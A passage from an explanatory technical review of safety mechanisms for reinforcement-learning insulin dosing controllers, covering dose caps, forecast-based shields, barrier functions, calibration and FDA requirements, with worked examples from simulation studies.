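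Seldonian Toolkit's *Example* applies this to one virtual adult who doses by the usual formula for meals and corrections. Each day, the simulation draws the carbohydrate ratio from between 5 and 15 grams per unit and the correction factor from between 15 and 25 mg/dL per unit. The algorithm searches for a smaller range, a third of the original area, that improves glucose control. It estimates how a new range would perform by reweighting past days whose settings fell inside that range. It must also establish with 95% confidence that low glucose, scored by how far and how long glucose is below 108 mg/dL, is on average no worse than under the original range.

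In 100 trials at each of ten data sizes, the Seldonian algorithm never returned a range that broke the requirement. The same method without the safety test sometimes did, even with up to 100 days of data. But the safety test also delays solutions. The Seldonian algorithm began returning them in some trials with about 15 days of data, but needed about 1,000 days, or nearly three years, to return one in every trial.

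The 95% applies to the average over many days and is not the probability that a particular dose is safe. A new range could also meet the requirement and still be dangerous, because the requirement is set relative to the original range, which had an average low-glucose score of −5.4. Under the scoring formula in the code, a patient whose glucose stayed at about 57 mg/dL all day would get the same score. On some simulated days under the original range, glucose dropped so low that the simulation had to stop.

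The confidence level also assumes that future days resemble the recorded ones. If the patient falls ill or the sensor starts to read too high, the test result no longer applies. The algorithm could run again, but it would need data from the changed conditions, so the patient would already have been exposed to them.

### Barriers that depend on a model

Barrier-based training, an approach from control theory, sets a requirement for every step instead of an average. Developers define a function *H* that is positive when the patient is safe, and require

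*H*(next step) ≥ 0.9 × *H*(this step)

If *H* starts at 60, it may fall to 54 in one step and to 48.6 in the next, and it can never become negative. In one version, the algorithm subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the policy breaks this rule during training.

For insulin, *H* has to account for insulin on board as well as current glucose. One choice is

*H* = *G* − *F* × *I* − 70

where *G* is glucose, *F* the correction factor and *I* the insulin on board beyond the basal supply. For someone at 180 mg/dL with 1 unit on board and a correction factor of 50, *H* is 60. The rule lets *H* fall by 6 in the next step, so the largest extra dose is 6/50, or 0.12 units. As the first unit acts, glucose and the insulin on board fall together, and *H* hardly changes.

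If every step satisfies the rule and the formula is correct, glucose stays above 70 mg/dL. Both conditions are hard to meet. If the person's true correction factor is 120, the real value of *H* is already −10, and even the permitted 0.12 units makes the coming low worse. A sensor that reads 60 mg/dL too high causes an error of the same size. A penalty during training also teaches the policy to follow the rule only in situations that occur in training, so the network may break it in others.

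### Would training on more patients be enough?

Kwon and colleagues deliberately trained each policy in their benchmark on only one patient, to represent a shortage of patient data. The natural objection is that a developer with a simulator could generate thousands of virtual patients and add exercise, missed meals and sensor faults. If a policy fails because its training was too narrow, the obvious remedy is to broaden it.

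Broader training would probably close part of the gap in the benchmark, which did not test how much. Fox and colleagues greatly reduced failures in hard-to-control patients just by varying the meals and sensor noise between training runs. Kwon and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on varied simulations made policies more robust, though those studies mainly measured reward, not whether safety limits still held. A policy with enough memory could also learn to estimate a person's insulin sensitivity from their response to earlier doses.

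Including an unusual patient in training does not guarantee that the policy will be safe for that patient. Suppose 99% of training patients have a correction factor of 50 and 1% have one of 120. All of them are at 180 mg/dL with identical histories, so the policy has to give everyone the same dose. The dose that minimizes the mean squared error from a target of 120 mg/dL is 1.16 units. It brings the ordinary patients to 122 mg/dL and the sensitive ones to 41, because the sensitive patients were too rare in training to change the dose much.

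Robust training looks for the policy that gives the best result for the worst-off patient in a chosen set, rather than the best average result. In this example, it would choose about 0.71 units, which leaves the ordinary patients at 145 mg/dL and the sensitive ones at 95. Neither group goes low, but 99% of patients have higher glucose than necessary. The policy also doesn't protect patients outside the chosen set. The same dose would still bring someone with a correction factor of 200 down to 39 mg/dL.

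Rare faults raise a similar difficulty. Kwon and colleagues trained each policy for 5 million steps, in which a fault that occurs once in 10,000 days would appear about twice. Developers can make known faults more frequent in the simulation, but they would struggle to confirm that the broader training had worked, because they would probably draw their tests from the same list of patients and faults they used in training.

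Despite these limits, broad training is useful. A policy trained on more kinds of patient and fault should propose fewer dangerous doses, so a check during use would have less to correct. The reason to add such a check is that it can work without anyone identifying the cause of the danger. For example, a cap on hourly insulin delivery limits an overdose in the same way whether the sensor has frozen or the patient is unusually sensitive to insulin.

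## Fixed limits on the dose

A cap on insulin delivery is a runtime constraint, a rule outside the policy that can change each proposed dose before the pump delivers it. Such a constraint can be written as a function *g* that takes the current information *x* and the proposed dose *u* and returns the permitted dose, *g*(*x*, *u*). The protection depends only on *g*. If *g* never returns more than 1 unit, the pump never delivers more than 1 unit at a time, even if the policy proposes 50.

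The simplest useful version combines three limits:

*g*(*x*, *u*) = 0, if *G* < *G*min

*g*(*x*, *u*) = min(*u*, *C*, max(0, *I*max − *I*)), otherwise

*G* is measured glucose, and *G*min is the level below which the rule withholds insulin. *C* is the maximum single dose. *I* is the insulin on board and *I*max is the most the rule allows, so *I*max − *I* is the remaining allowance. These doses are on top of the basal supply, which the pump can also stop when glucose is low.

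For example, the limits might be a threshold of 80 mg/dL, a cap of 2 units and an allowance of 4 units. Suppose the policy proposes 3.6 units for someone at 250 mg/dL who has 3.2 units on board. The cap would permit 2 units, but only 0.8 units of the allowance remain, so the pump delivers 0.8 units.

The function never returns more than the policy proposed, so it cannot turn a safe dose into an overdose. It can still do harm by withholding insulin that the person needs. If glucose stays high as a result, the policy may propose a larger dose later.

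An engineer can work out what this function does for every possible input, which isn't feasible for a network with 96 inputs. However, the formula as written would not suspend insulin when a reading is missing, because in standard computer arithmetic, testing whether a missing value is below 80 returns false. The software needs an explicit rule for missing readings, such as giving no extra insulin.

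These limits would stop some of the failures described earlier. The faulty rule *f*2 gave 6 units when the software recorded a lost signal as 0, and suspension would reduce that dose to zero. A jump from a false 0 to a true 150 mg/dL added 7.5 units to another policy's dose, and a 2-unit cap would cut the dose to 2 units.

### What each limit can and cannot do

Suspension stops new insulin, but the insulin already on board keeps lowering glucose. With a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, someone at 85 mg/dL with 1.5 units on board is heading for 10 mg/dL, yet a suspension threshold of 80 mg/dL has not triggered. Raising the threshold gives earlier protection but withholds insulin more often from people who are in no danger.

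A cap on each dose must be high enough for ordinary treatment. At 10 grams of carbohydrate per unit, a 60-gram meal needs 6 units. A controller that can give only one 1-unit dose an hour would take five hours to deliver them, and glucose would be very high for most of that time. One solution is a low cap for doses the controller starts by itself and a higher one for a meal the user has announced. The announcement provides evidence that does not come from the sensor, but it is misleading if the person then skips the meal.

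Fox and colleagues limited the single dose by capping the delivery rate at 43.2 times each patient's basal rate. For someone whose basal supply is 20 units a day, this allows about 3 units in five minutes. Over an hour it allows 36 units, nearly as much as that person might use in a whole day.

Minimum spacing closes this gap by setting the extra dose to zero until a time τ has passed since the last one. The total over *T* hours is then at most *C*(*T*/τ + 1). With a cap of 1 unit and doses an hour apart, the controller can give at most 4 units in three hours. Without spacing, it could give 12 units an hour. Spacing cannot apply to the basal supply, which must continue between doses.

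The insulin-on-board allowance limits how far glucose can still fall because of insulin already given. With a correction factor *F*, that fall is at most *F* × *I*max, or 200 mg/dL for an allowance of 4 units. But the allowance refills as the body uses insulin. If the body uses a quarter of the insulin on board each hour, a controller that keeps dosing up to the limit can deliver another unit every hour indefinitely. Limiting the total over a longer period requires a separate cap.

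### The frozen sensor under a cap

When the sensor freezes at 300 mg/dL while true glucose falls to 120, suspension never triggers because the reading stays far above any threshold. It would not trigger even if true glucose fell to 40. The dose cap still works because it does not use the reading.

The cap also applies when the reading is correct. After one dose, a true 120 eventually falls to 120 − 50*C*, and a true 300 falls only to 300 − 50*C*:

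| Cap on the dose | If true glucose is 120 | If true glucose is 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 95 | 275 |
| 1 unit | 70 | 250 |
| 2 units | 20 | 200 |
| No cap (3.6 units) | −60 | 120 |

With a cap of 1 unit, the person with the frozen sensor ends at 70 mg/dL, the edge of hypoglycaemia, and the person whose glucose really is 300 mg/dL remains well above range. Raising the cap to 2 units lowers both results by 50 mg/dL, which is a modest improvement for the second person but takes the first to a dangerous 20 mg/dL.

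The comparison favours the lower cap, though by less than it appears from the table, because correct high readings are far more common than frozen sensors and the lower cap slows treatment after each one. If the controller can give at most 1 unit an hour, someone who needs 3.6 units receives the last of it three hours late. This delay is usually bearable, since the controller can add insulin later but cannot remove any.

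The person with the frozen sensor receives the same doses over those three hours. The readings and dose records are identical in the two cases, so any rule that relies on them must treat both people the same way. A cap and spacing slow the overdose but don't stop it. Adding a limit of 1 unit of insulin on board reduces the total to 1.75 units in three hours, which would still eventually lower a true glucose of 120 mg/dL to about 32 mg/dL. The slower pace allows time for an alarm, a finger-prick test or another person to reveal the fault.

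A safe cap also depends on the patient. To keep one dose from causing hypoglycaemia, *C* must be no more than (*G* − 70)/*F*, where *G* is true glucose and *F* is the correction factor. At 120 mg/dL, the cap can be at most 1 unit for a correction factor of 50, but only 0.42 units for a correction factor of 120. For someone already at 70, no extra dose is safe. Developers therefore have to decide how low true glucose might be when the sensor fails, and a fixed cap protects only down to that level.

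### Matching the limit to the fault

A limit is useful against a fault only if it rests on information that the fault has not corrupted:

| Limit | Information it uses | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension at low glucose | Latest reading | A sensor that reads too high |
| Maximum single dose | Proposed dose only | Repeated doses, or an unusually sensitive patient |
| Minimum spacing | Clock and dose record | One large dose |
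| Insulin-on-board allowance | Dose record and an assumed rate of decay | An injection the pump did not record, or insulin that acts for longer than assumed |

The insulin-on-board allowance works during a sensor fault only if *I*max is a fixed number. Some dosing rules instead let the permitted insulin rise with glucose, so a false reading of 300 mg/dL raises the limit just when it is needed. Giving a fixed share of the calculated correction, such as the 60% in Tandem's rule, has a similar weakness because it reduces the error but sets no maximum.

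A leaking infusion site has the opposite effect. The record includes insulin that never reached the body, so the allowance appears to be used up and the rule blocks insulin that the person needs. Combining limits that use different information protects better against overdose, but each added limit also increases the risk of giving too little insulin.

### Making zero an easy answer

Some experimental evidence supports building restraint into the range of possible doses. When Fox and colleagues removed the half of the output range that means "no insulin", the failure rate for one virtual child rose from 0% to 6.6%.

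The output function may explain this. In the original design, any negative input to the final tanh function produces a dose of zero. If the shifted version instead spreads the output range evenly between zero and 3 units, an input of −1 would give about 0.36 units every five minutes, or 4.3 units an hour. That is roughly five times the basal rate of someone who needs 20 basal units a day. An input of −2 would still give about 0.65 units an hour. The policy can bring the dose close to zero only by producing very large negative values, so small errors in the network lead to steady unneeded insulin.

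The result shows that the way software converts a network's output into a dose can greatly affect safety. However, the experiment covered only one patient. The output range also affects what the policy experiences during training, so the result does not directly show what a limit added after training would do.

A related test supports fitting the range to the patient. In four hard-to-control patients, removing the individual scaling of doses raised the median risk index from 9.92 to 11.23. The effect is smaller than the one on the child, and it concerns average control rather than lethally low blood sugar.

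### Rules that add insulin or food

Not every fixed rule only reduces doses. Kwon and colleagues tested a rule-based shield modelled on the low-glucose suspension in commercial pumps and on the insulin-on-board checks in dose calculators. It follows three rules:

- Below 70 mg/dL, it blocks all boluses and makes the policy recommend rescue carbohydrate, for example 15 grams.
- Above 250 mg/dL with less than 2 units on board, it makes the policy recommend a correction bolus.
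- Below 100 mg/dL and falling, it blocks boluses.

This shield often made glucose control worse. A forced correction could overshoot and cause low glucose. The rescue carbohydrate given in response then pushed glucose high again, causing large swings.

For example, suppose someone at 260 mg/dL has 1.5 units of insulin on board, so the shield requires a correction. If the policy chooses 3 units, the total of 4.5 units is enough to lower glucose to 35 mg/dL. Once glucose is below 70, the shield requires 15 grams of carbohydrate at every five-minute step, although food takes longer than that to work. At the ratios used earlier, three portions would raise glucose by about 225 mg/dL, back to near the level that forces another correction.

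The fixed threshold of 2 units of insulin on board probably adds to the problem. Kwon and colleagues' virtual patients weigh between about 24 and 111 kilograms. Two units might lower a large adult's glucose by less than 100 mg/dL and a small child's by several hundred.

A sensor frozen at 300 mg/dL would make the correction rule dangerous. Whenever the insulin on board dropped below 2 units, the shield would require another bolus, even if the policy had correctly proposed none. The benchmark did not include this fault, but the consequence follows from the rule.

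When a policy was as poor as those trained by PCPO, the fixed rules could still do better than a more sophisticated shield that compares forecasts for the policy's preferred actions. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to the forecasting shield's reliance on the policy's preferences. Overriding the policy makes more sense when most of its proposals are bad.

Kwon and colleagues' simulator capped and spaced boluses both with and without the shield, so the experiment measured the effect of adding further rules, two of which could order an action that the policy had not chosen. These results are therefore not evidence against caps or spacing.

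### A multiplier in place of a cap

Zhao and colleagues' "dual safety mechanism" combines a training-time measure with a runtime one. The training reward lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as glucose moves away from 112.5 mg/dL. It is halved outside the target range and drops to zero below 50 mg/dL. Because the reward is never negative, the policy cannot increase its total reward by ending a run early.

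After the policy proposes a dose, a separate module multiplies it by

(*G*/112.517) × (*G*/*G*previous)²

where *G* is the latest glucose reading and *G*previous the one before it. The multiplier is zero when *G* is below 80 mg/dL. The module also reduces insulin at night, with factors of 0.8 after 8 pm and 0.6 before 3 am.

For a steady reading of 90 mg/dL, the multiplier is a suitably cautious 0.8. For a reading frozen at 300 mg/dL, it is about 2.67, so a proposal of 1 unit becomes 2.67 units. Even if the night factor of 0.6 also applies, the dose increases by 60%. The module raises the dose when the glucose reading is high, as intended, but this enlarges an overdose when the reading is false.

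Sudden changes in the reading have a larger effect because the formula squares the ratio between successive readings. Suppose someone lies on the sensor and it reads 60 mg/dL while true glucose is steady at 120. When the reading returns to 120, the multiplier for that step is about 4.3. A cap applied after the multiplication would limit the damage in both examples.

In simulation, the complete controller kept glucose in range for a median of 87.45% of the time, and no patient went below 50 mg/dL. The safety test was limited to one ten-day run for each of 30 virtual patients. By the rule of three, 30 runs without a failure give a 95% upper confidence limit of about 10% on the failure rate per run.

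It is also unclear how much the safety module contributed. Zhao and colleagues tested the controller without their improvements to the training algorithm on one patient, but did not report a test without the module. The controller's largest dose in testing was 0.52 units per three-minute step, although the simulated pump accepted up to 30 units. Its doses were therefore small mostly because the policy had learned to give small ones, and it might not do so on an unfamiliar input.

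### Limits in marketed pumps

Commercial systems use several of these limits, usually with conventional dosing algorithms. Some controllers only suspend insulin. FDA's *Product Classification* defines them as controllers that temporarily stop and resume delivery based on set thresholds and incoming glucose levels. FDA cleared one such controller, Medtronic's Predictive Low Glucose Technology, in February 2026, according to a clearance letter hosted by Innolitics. Suspension can prevent many ordinary lows, but it relies on the sensor, so it gives no protection when readings are falsely high.

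According to Innolitics, Tandem's t:slim X2 pump lets the user set a maximum basal rate. Such a limit does not depend on glucose readings, so it would still hold if a sensor froze.

After 20 minutes without sensor readings, and while a new sensor warms up, the Omnipod 5 system gives no more insulin than the basal supply programmed in advance, according to Innolitics. Full automation resumes with the next valid reading. This limit works well for a lost signal because it uses information stored before the fault. A frozen sensor that keeps transmitting 300 mg/dL would not trigger the limit, because data would still be arriving.

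Another approach is to use a separate measurement. According to Innolitics, the iLet system lets users enter readings from a finger-prick meter for a limited time when the sensor is temporarily unavailable. The meter measures glucose independently of the sensor, so a reading would also reveal a frozen sensor if someone had a reason to take one.

### Doctors as the limit in human trials

In the best-known human trial of reinforcement learning for insulin, by Wang and colleagues, doctors screened the doses. They could reject any recommendation and adopted 90.2% of them. Unlike a fixed formula, a doctor can notice that a reading does not match how the patient looks, or remember a missed meal.

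Doctors' scrutiny may also weaken with familiarity. In an earlier stage of the work, endocrinologists reviewed the system's regimens twice, at least two weeks apart. They were more willing to adopt them the second time, at a rate of 77.5%. Wang and colleagues interpret this as growing trust, but the adoption rate doesn't show whether that trust was deserved or came from "automation bias". FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) warns of this bias, the tendency to believe automated information without verifying it.

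Human review is also too slow for an insulin pump. The hospital system divided each day into seven periods, while a pump controller acts every five minutes. Software therefore has to apply the limit to each dose, although a person can still supervise the controller.

### What US regulators require

US rules for automated dosing software come from FDA's authorisation of Tandem's Control-IQ in December 2019. The agency created a new device category for it, the "interoperable automated glycemic controller", which covers software that calculates doses from glucose and other inputs and commands a connected pump. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) added the category to federal regulations as 21 CFR 862.1356, with "special controls" that every such device must meet.

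The regulation requires clinical data from the people who will use the device and, where FDA considers it necessary, monitoring for rare harms after the device goes on sale. Several other requirements concern faults, with varying relevance to a sensor frozen at 300 mg/dL:

| Requirement | Relevance to the frozen sensor |
|---|---|
| Operate safely when incoming data are outside specified bounds | Little, because 300 is an ordinary reading |
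| Keep treatment safe when communication fails | None while the sensor keeps transmitting |
| Show that validated measures control all hazards | Strong, if the manufacturer has identified this fault |
| Take glucose data only from an approved type of sensor | Makes the fault less likely |
| Record commands, malfunctions and alarms | Helps investigators afterwards |

The regulation sets no maximum dose in units. A single number would be hard to justify because insulin needs differ so much between people. Manufacturers have to choose their own limits and show that the device is safe within those limits. When FDA authorised Control-IQ, it acknowledged that wrong calculations and commands could occur despite its assessment, MobiHealthNews reported.

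The agency's 2023 guidance is more specific about what manufacturers should explain, but it is not binding. It covers all medical devices that automatically adjust treatment based on a measurement of the body, including ventilators and anaesthesia machines. For devices that deliver drugs, FDA recommends describing how the design keeps to the drug's labelling, for example on the maximum rate and the cumulative amount over time. These correspond to a cap on each dose and a cap on the total. FDA also asks manufacturers to consider persistent sensor errors, differences between patients, and whether the device needs to monitor its sensor for faults.

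For learned controllers, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the model, its training and how well the training data represent the intended patients. Its guidance gives no specific recommendations on the machine-learning parts of a design, such as how to limit a policy's doses on unfamiliar inputs. The agency advises developers to discuss the algorithm's design and test plan with it before applying for authorisation.

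## Checking each dose against a forecast

A fixed limit checks a dose against current information, such as the latest reading or the insulin on board, but most of the harm from an overdose comes later. Suppose a policy proposes 2 units for two people who are both at 150 mg/dL with no insulin on board beyond the basal supply. One has just eaten 40 grams of carbohydrate, which needs 4 units, and the other won't eat for hours. A cap of 2 units permits the dose in both cases. A forecast that includes the meal can show that the dose is too small for the first person and would eventually take the second to 50 mg/dL.

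A forecast can also warn of low blood sugar earlier than a suspension threshold, which does not account for insulin still active in the body. The earlier warning would leave time to eat.

A shield that relies on such forecasts is called a predictive shield. Kwon and colleagues ran the most detailed test of one for insulin. They added it to the same constrained policies that had controlled glucose less well in new patients than in the patient they were trained on.

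### How the shield works

These policies choose from a fixed list of bolus sizes and meal sizes, and give each combination a probability. Before the system acts, the shield adjusts those probabilities:

1. Below 60 mg/dL, it pushes the choice towards rescue carbohydrate, for example 15 grams, and away from every bolus. This step uses no forecast.
2. Between 70 and 180 mg/dL, it discourages every bolus setting above the lowest two.
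3. At 80 mg/dL or above, it takes the bolus sizes that the policy rates most probable and pairs each with every meal size.
4. It forecasts glucose over the next two hours for each pair, in five-minute steps.
5. It penalises any pair whose forecast drops below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper limit set somewhat below 180.

If no pair earns a penalty at the last step, the forecasts change nothing.

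The forecasts come from a neural network that takes in recent glucose, insulin and food, and the time and size of the next scheduled meal. It produces several basic patterns of glucose change. A least-squares calculation then finds the mixture of patterns that best fits the patient's recent data, so the forecast adapts to a new person without retraining the network. Adding the predicted changes to the latest reading gives the forecast glucose levels.

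### The theorem

Kwon and colleagues prove that a shield of this kind prevents hypoglycaemia if its forecasts are good enough. Write *Ĝ* for forecast glucose and *G* for true glucose. The proof assumes that, with a probability of at least 1 − α, the forecast is never more than 10 mg/dL too high at any time in the next two hours:

*Ĝ* − *G* ≤ 10

The shield permits a dose only if *Ĝ* ≥ 80 throughout the same two hours. Whenever the assumption holds, it follows that

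*G* ≥ *Ĝ* − 10 ≥ 80 − 10 = 70

so true glucose stays at or above 70 mg/dL with a probability of at least 1 − α. A forecast that is too low does not threaten this result. It only makes the shield block doses that would have been safe. The same reasoning, turned round, gives a guarantee against high glucose.

The theorem reduces a claim about glucose to one about forecast errors. The proof is correct, and it is very short because it assumes that those errors are small. Someone still has to show that they are, which is nearly all of the difficulty.

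### How good the forecasts were

The 10 mg/dL margin is about twice the forecaster's root-mean-square error of 4.42 mg/dL in its main test, which used simulated data that Kwon and colleagues had held out of training. Errors were much larger in a second test, on unseen patients. For type 1 diabetes, the average error was 12.8 mg/dL in adults, 16.3 in adolescents and 30.0 in children. Fitting the mixture to each patient reduced the average error by only 1% to 10% across the groups.

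The assumption concerns the largest overestimate in the whole two hours. With an average error of 30 mg/dL, overestimates of more than 10 mg/dL can hardly be rare unless nearly all the errors are underestimates. The average error does not refute the assumption outright, because only overestimates count against it and Kwon and colleagues did not report the direction of the errors. They also did not estimate α.

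Sensor error alone can use up the margin. In the simulator, the sensor's scale drifts by up to 10% either way, so a true glucose level of 110 mg/dL can appear as 121. The forecast starts from the latest reading, so it would then start 11 mg/dL too high.

A small α doesn't guarantee that the shield will block most dangerous doses. Suppose a policy proposes 10,000 doses, of which 100 are dangerous, and the forecast is more than 10 mg/dL too high for exactly those 100. The forecaster meets the assumption with α = 1%, but the shield lets every dangerous dose through. This is an extreme case, but errors may well be concentrated on unusual doses. Kwon and colleagues trained the forecaster on records of a policy that already controlled glucose fairly well, so the training data contained few overdoses.

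The guarantee also applies to one decision at a time. With α = 1% and 288 decisions a day, it allows up to 2.88 failures a day on average, where a failure is a permitted action followed by glucose below 70 mg/dL within two hours. A single brief low falls within the two-hour windows of about 24 decisions and can count as a failure for each, so 2.88 failures a day could mean one low about every eight days. Kwon and colleagues' simulator accepts at most eight boluses a day, which limits failures after a bolus to an average of 0.08 a day, or one in about 12 days. A pump controller that can add insulin every five minutes has no such limit. To keep the chance of any failure in a day below 1% without further assumptions, α would have to be about 0.0035%.

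### Insulin that acts after the forecast ends

A dangerous dose can pass a check based on a two-hour forecast, even if the forecast is perfect. Suppose someone at 140 mg/dL receives 2 unneeded units of insulin, each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, and a quarter of the remaining insulin acts each hour. After two hours, 0.875 units have acted and glucose is at about 96 mg/dL, still above 80. The other 1.125 units then lower it to 40.

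The shield would detect the danger at a later decision, when it could no longer remove the insulin. It could still recommend food. Kwon and colleagues' virtual patients always eat when the system recommends it during a low, but a real person may be asleep. A longer forecast would include more of the insulin's effect, but forecasts usually become less accurate further ahead. Yamagata and colleagues' planner looked four hours ahead, and even that was sometimes too short.

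### Penalties in place of prohibitions

The theorem assumes that the shield blocks unsafe doses, but the version Kwon and colleagues tested only makes them less likely. It adds a penalty of −5, −10 or −15 to the logarithm of an unsafe action's probability, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add to 1. A penalty of −5 divides the odds of an unsafe action by about 148.

If the policy gives an unsafe dose a probability of 90% and a safe one 10%, this penalty reduces the unsafe dose's probability to 5.7%. If the unsafe dose starts at 99.9%, its probability only falls to 87%, whereas a penalty of −15 would reduce it to about 0.03%. The weaker penalty gives the least protection when the policy assigns a very high probability to an unsafe dose, which can happen on an unfamiliar input.

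A penalty also doesn't affect the choice between two actions that both receive it. As the rule is written, this happens whenever glucose is already above the upper limit. At 250 mg/dL, every forecast starts too high, so every pair the shield checks gets the same penalty, including pairs that would later cause a severe low. The penalty therefore doesn't change the relative odds of a sensible correction and an overdose. Bolus sizes that the policy rated less probable get no penalty, because the shield never checked them.

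Kwon and colleagues turned off the shield's forecasts between 60 and 80 mg/dL because small amounts of noise made the shield repeatedly recommend rescue carbohydrate. As a result, someone at 78 mg/dL with 1 unit of insulin on board is heading for 28 mg/dL, but the shield does not recommend carbohydrate until the reading drops below 60. The simulator gives some protection by rejecting any bolus when glucose is below 70 mg/dL.

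### What the shield achieved in simulation

Despite these weaknesses, the shield improved most policies. The gains were largest in type 2 diabetes with a pump, where PPO-Lag's time in range rose by 14.15 percentage points to 92.95%, and CPO's rose by 13.54 points to 95.05%. In type 1 diabetes, six of the eight algorithms gained between 3 and 8 points, while CUP and PCPO lost a fraction of a point.

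Results were more mixed in type 2 diabetes without a pump. TRPO-Lag gained 0.67 points, RCPO 0.93 and PPO-Lag 4.46, but glucose became more variable under all three. Kwon and colleagues suggest that rescue carbohydrate causes the extra variation by sharply raising glucose from a low. That is plausible, since PPO-Lag's rate of low-glucose events fell from 17.4% to 9.4% in the same test. CRPO gained the most in this group, 11.80 points, but its reported spread between repeated runs is exactly zero. Other algorithms varied by up to 6 points, so CRPO's result may come from a single run.

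Time in range says little about lows. For new patients with type 1 diabetes, Kwon and colleagues reported these rates of low- and high-glucose events, here for five of the algorithms:

| Algorithm | Lows, no shield | Lows, forecasts | Lows, fixed rules | Highs, no shield | Highs, forecasts | Highs, fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 12.4% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 7.1% |
| PPO-Lag | 13.3% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 14.2% |
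| TRPO-Lag | 13.4% | 6.1% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.7% | 11.0% |
| RCPO | 11.9% | 8.5% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 10.2% |
| CRPO | 13.1% | 10.3% | 2.3% | 2.9% | 0.3% | 12.7% |

The rule-based shield prevented more blood sugar lows than the predictive shield, but it led to many more highs and usually made overall control worse. The predictive shield was the better compromise, but these figures would not be a reason to choose it if the only aim were to avoid a fatal overdose. They also do not separate mild lows from lethal ones, so they cannot show which shield better prevents the worst doses.

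The predictive shield intervened in about 28% to 34% of decisions for every algorithm except PCPO. Because it acts routinely, not just in emergencies, the shield and controller need to be tested together. The shield also slows the system down. On ordinary server processors, the CPO tests took 346 seconds with the shield and 11 seconds without it. A controller that acts every five minutes probably has time for the extra computation, though a wearable pump has much less computing power than a server.

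The main tests assumed that patients followed every accepted recommendation. When patients followed only half of them, the shield still added 3.6 points for CPO and 5.0 for PPO-Lag. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers reported results for whichever penalty size gave the best time in range.

Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that unannounced meals or acute stress may invalidate the forecasts. An unexpected meal makes the forecast too low, so the immediate error is on the safe side. Skipping a scheduled meal is more dangerous because the forecast includes the next meal in the schedule. At the ratios used earlier, skipping a meal with 40 grams of carbohydrate would eventually make the forecast 200 mg/dL too high.

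### Calibrating the margin

Conformal calibration replaces the fixed margin of 10 mg/dL, which is a guess, with one based on measured forecast errors. Developers compare past forecasts with what happened and find, for example, that 95% of them were no more than 18 mg/dL too high. The check then subtracts 18 mg/dL from each new forecast before judging the dose. This works for any forecaster, however crude, provided that new cases resemble the calibration cases, which unfamiliar inputs do not. Kwon and colleagues similarly note that the guarantees of earlier shields of this type often fail when the environment changes.

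Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation*, applied the method to insulin in a controller called TSODE. Every three minutes, a simple learned policy proposes up to 3 units, and a neural network forecasts glucose for the next 30 minutes. The software checks the average forecast, weighted toward the near future, and how fast glucose is expected to fall. If either fails after calibration, the software searches for the largest lower dose that passes and gives no insulin if none does. It then applies fixed limits to the result, including one on insulin on board.

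A 30-minute forecast misses most of a dose's effect. If the body uses a quarter of the insulin on board each hour, only about 13% of a dose has acted after half an hour, compared with 44% after two hours. For a 3-unit dose that eventually lowers glucose by 150 mg/dL, the forecast would include a fall of only 20 mg/dL. The check can catch a low that is already developing, but it captures little of the new dose's effect, so the fixed limit on insulin on board has to prevent most of the delayed harm.

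TSODE also skips the forecast check when glucose is high and rising, presumably to avoid delaying treatment after a meal. If a sensor drifts upwards, its falsely high readings would therefore turn off the check while making an overdose more likely.

In simulated adults, TSODE kept glucose in range 83.75% of the time according to the paper's table and conclusion, though its abstract gives 87.9%. Glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 8.83% of the time, or more than two hours a day. With the PID controller in the same test, that figure was 21.76%, but average glucose was only 98.5 mg/dL, so its target seems to have been set too low. In tests by Fox and colleagues, the median for a PID controller was about 2%.

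Liu and colleagues also trained TSODE on two adults and tested it on a third, whose glucose was in range 88.9% of the time and below 70 mg/dL 3.8% of the time. They compare this with 75.1% in range under PID, but their table lists that figure for a different adult. For the third adult, the table lists 89.25% in range and 9.99% below 70 mg/dL under PID. On an unseen patient, TSODE therefore achieved about the same time in range as PID, with less time below 70 mg/dL. This result comes from only one virtual person.

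### Learning the risk directly

A controller can also estimate the danger of each dose without forecasting a glucose curve. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to estimate the risk, from 0 to 1, that each candidate dose will soon lead to an unsafe glucose level. The controller discards doses with a risk above 0.25. If this rules out every dose, it gives the least risky one.

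The risk also affects how the controller ranks the remaining doses. Five critics estimate the value of each dose, and the controller combines the highest and lowest estimates:

(1 − ρ) × highest + ρ × lowest

where ρ is the risk. If the estimates range from 4 to 10, a dose with a risk of 0.05 scores 9.7 and one with a risk of 0.2 scores 8.8. Disagreement between the critics therefore counts against a dose, but mainly when the risk network already considers the dose dangerous. If that network wrongly reports a risk near zero, the controller uses the most optimistic critic, which is the opposite of what an unfamiliar input calls for.

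A risk check does not necessarily reduce the time spent with low glucose. In ten virtual adults, the risk-gated controller had the highest time in range of the seven methods tested, 82.0%, but glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 4.2% of the time. An ordinary policy trained with the PPO algorithm had 77.3% in range and 2.2% below. In adolescents, the risk-gated controller did better than PPO on both measures, with 71.6% in range compared with 65.7%, and 11.2% below compared with 13.8%. Results varied widely between patients in both groups.

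The risk network's predictions matched the risk calculated afterwards almost perfectly, and in 98% of steps the two agreed on whether a dose exceeded the 0.25 limit. But the later calculation used the controller's own risk formula and the next glucose reading, taken three minutes later. The match shows that the network learned what it was trained to predict, but not that it can foresee low glucose several hours ahead. Liu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on learned risk estimates, and against using the method in new conditions without enough validation.

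### Comparing whole sequences of doses

Model predictive control is normally used instead of a learned policy, but it can also limit one. The system in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) simulates 30 possible sequences of six doses before each decision. It uses a learned model to forecast glucose after every dose and discards any sequence predicted to lead to an unsafe level. It then gives the first dose of the best remaining sequence. If all 30 are unsafe, a rule-based controller adjusts the policy's dose.

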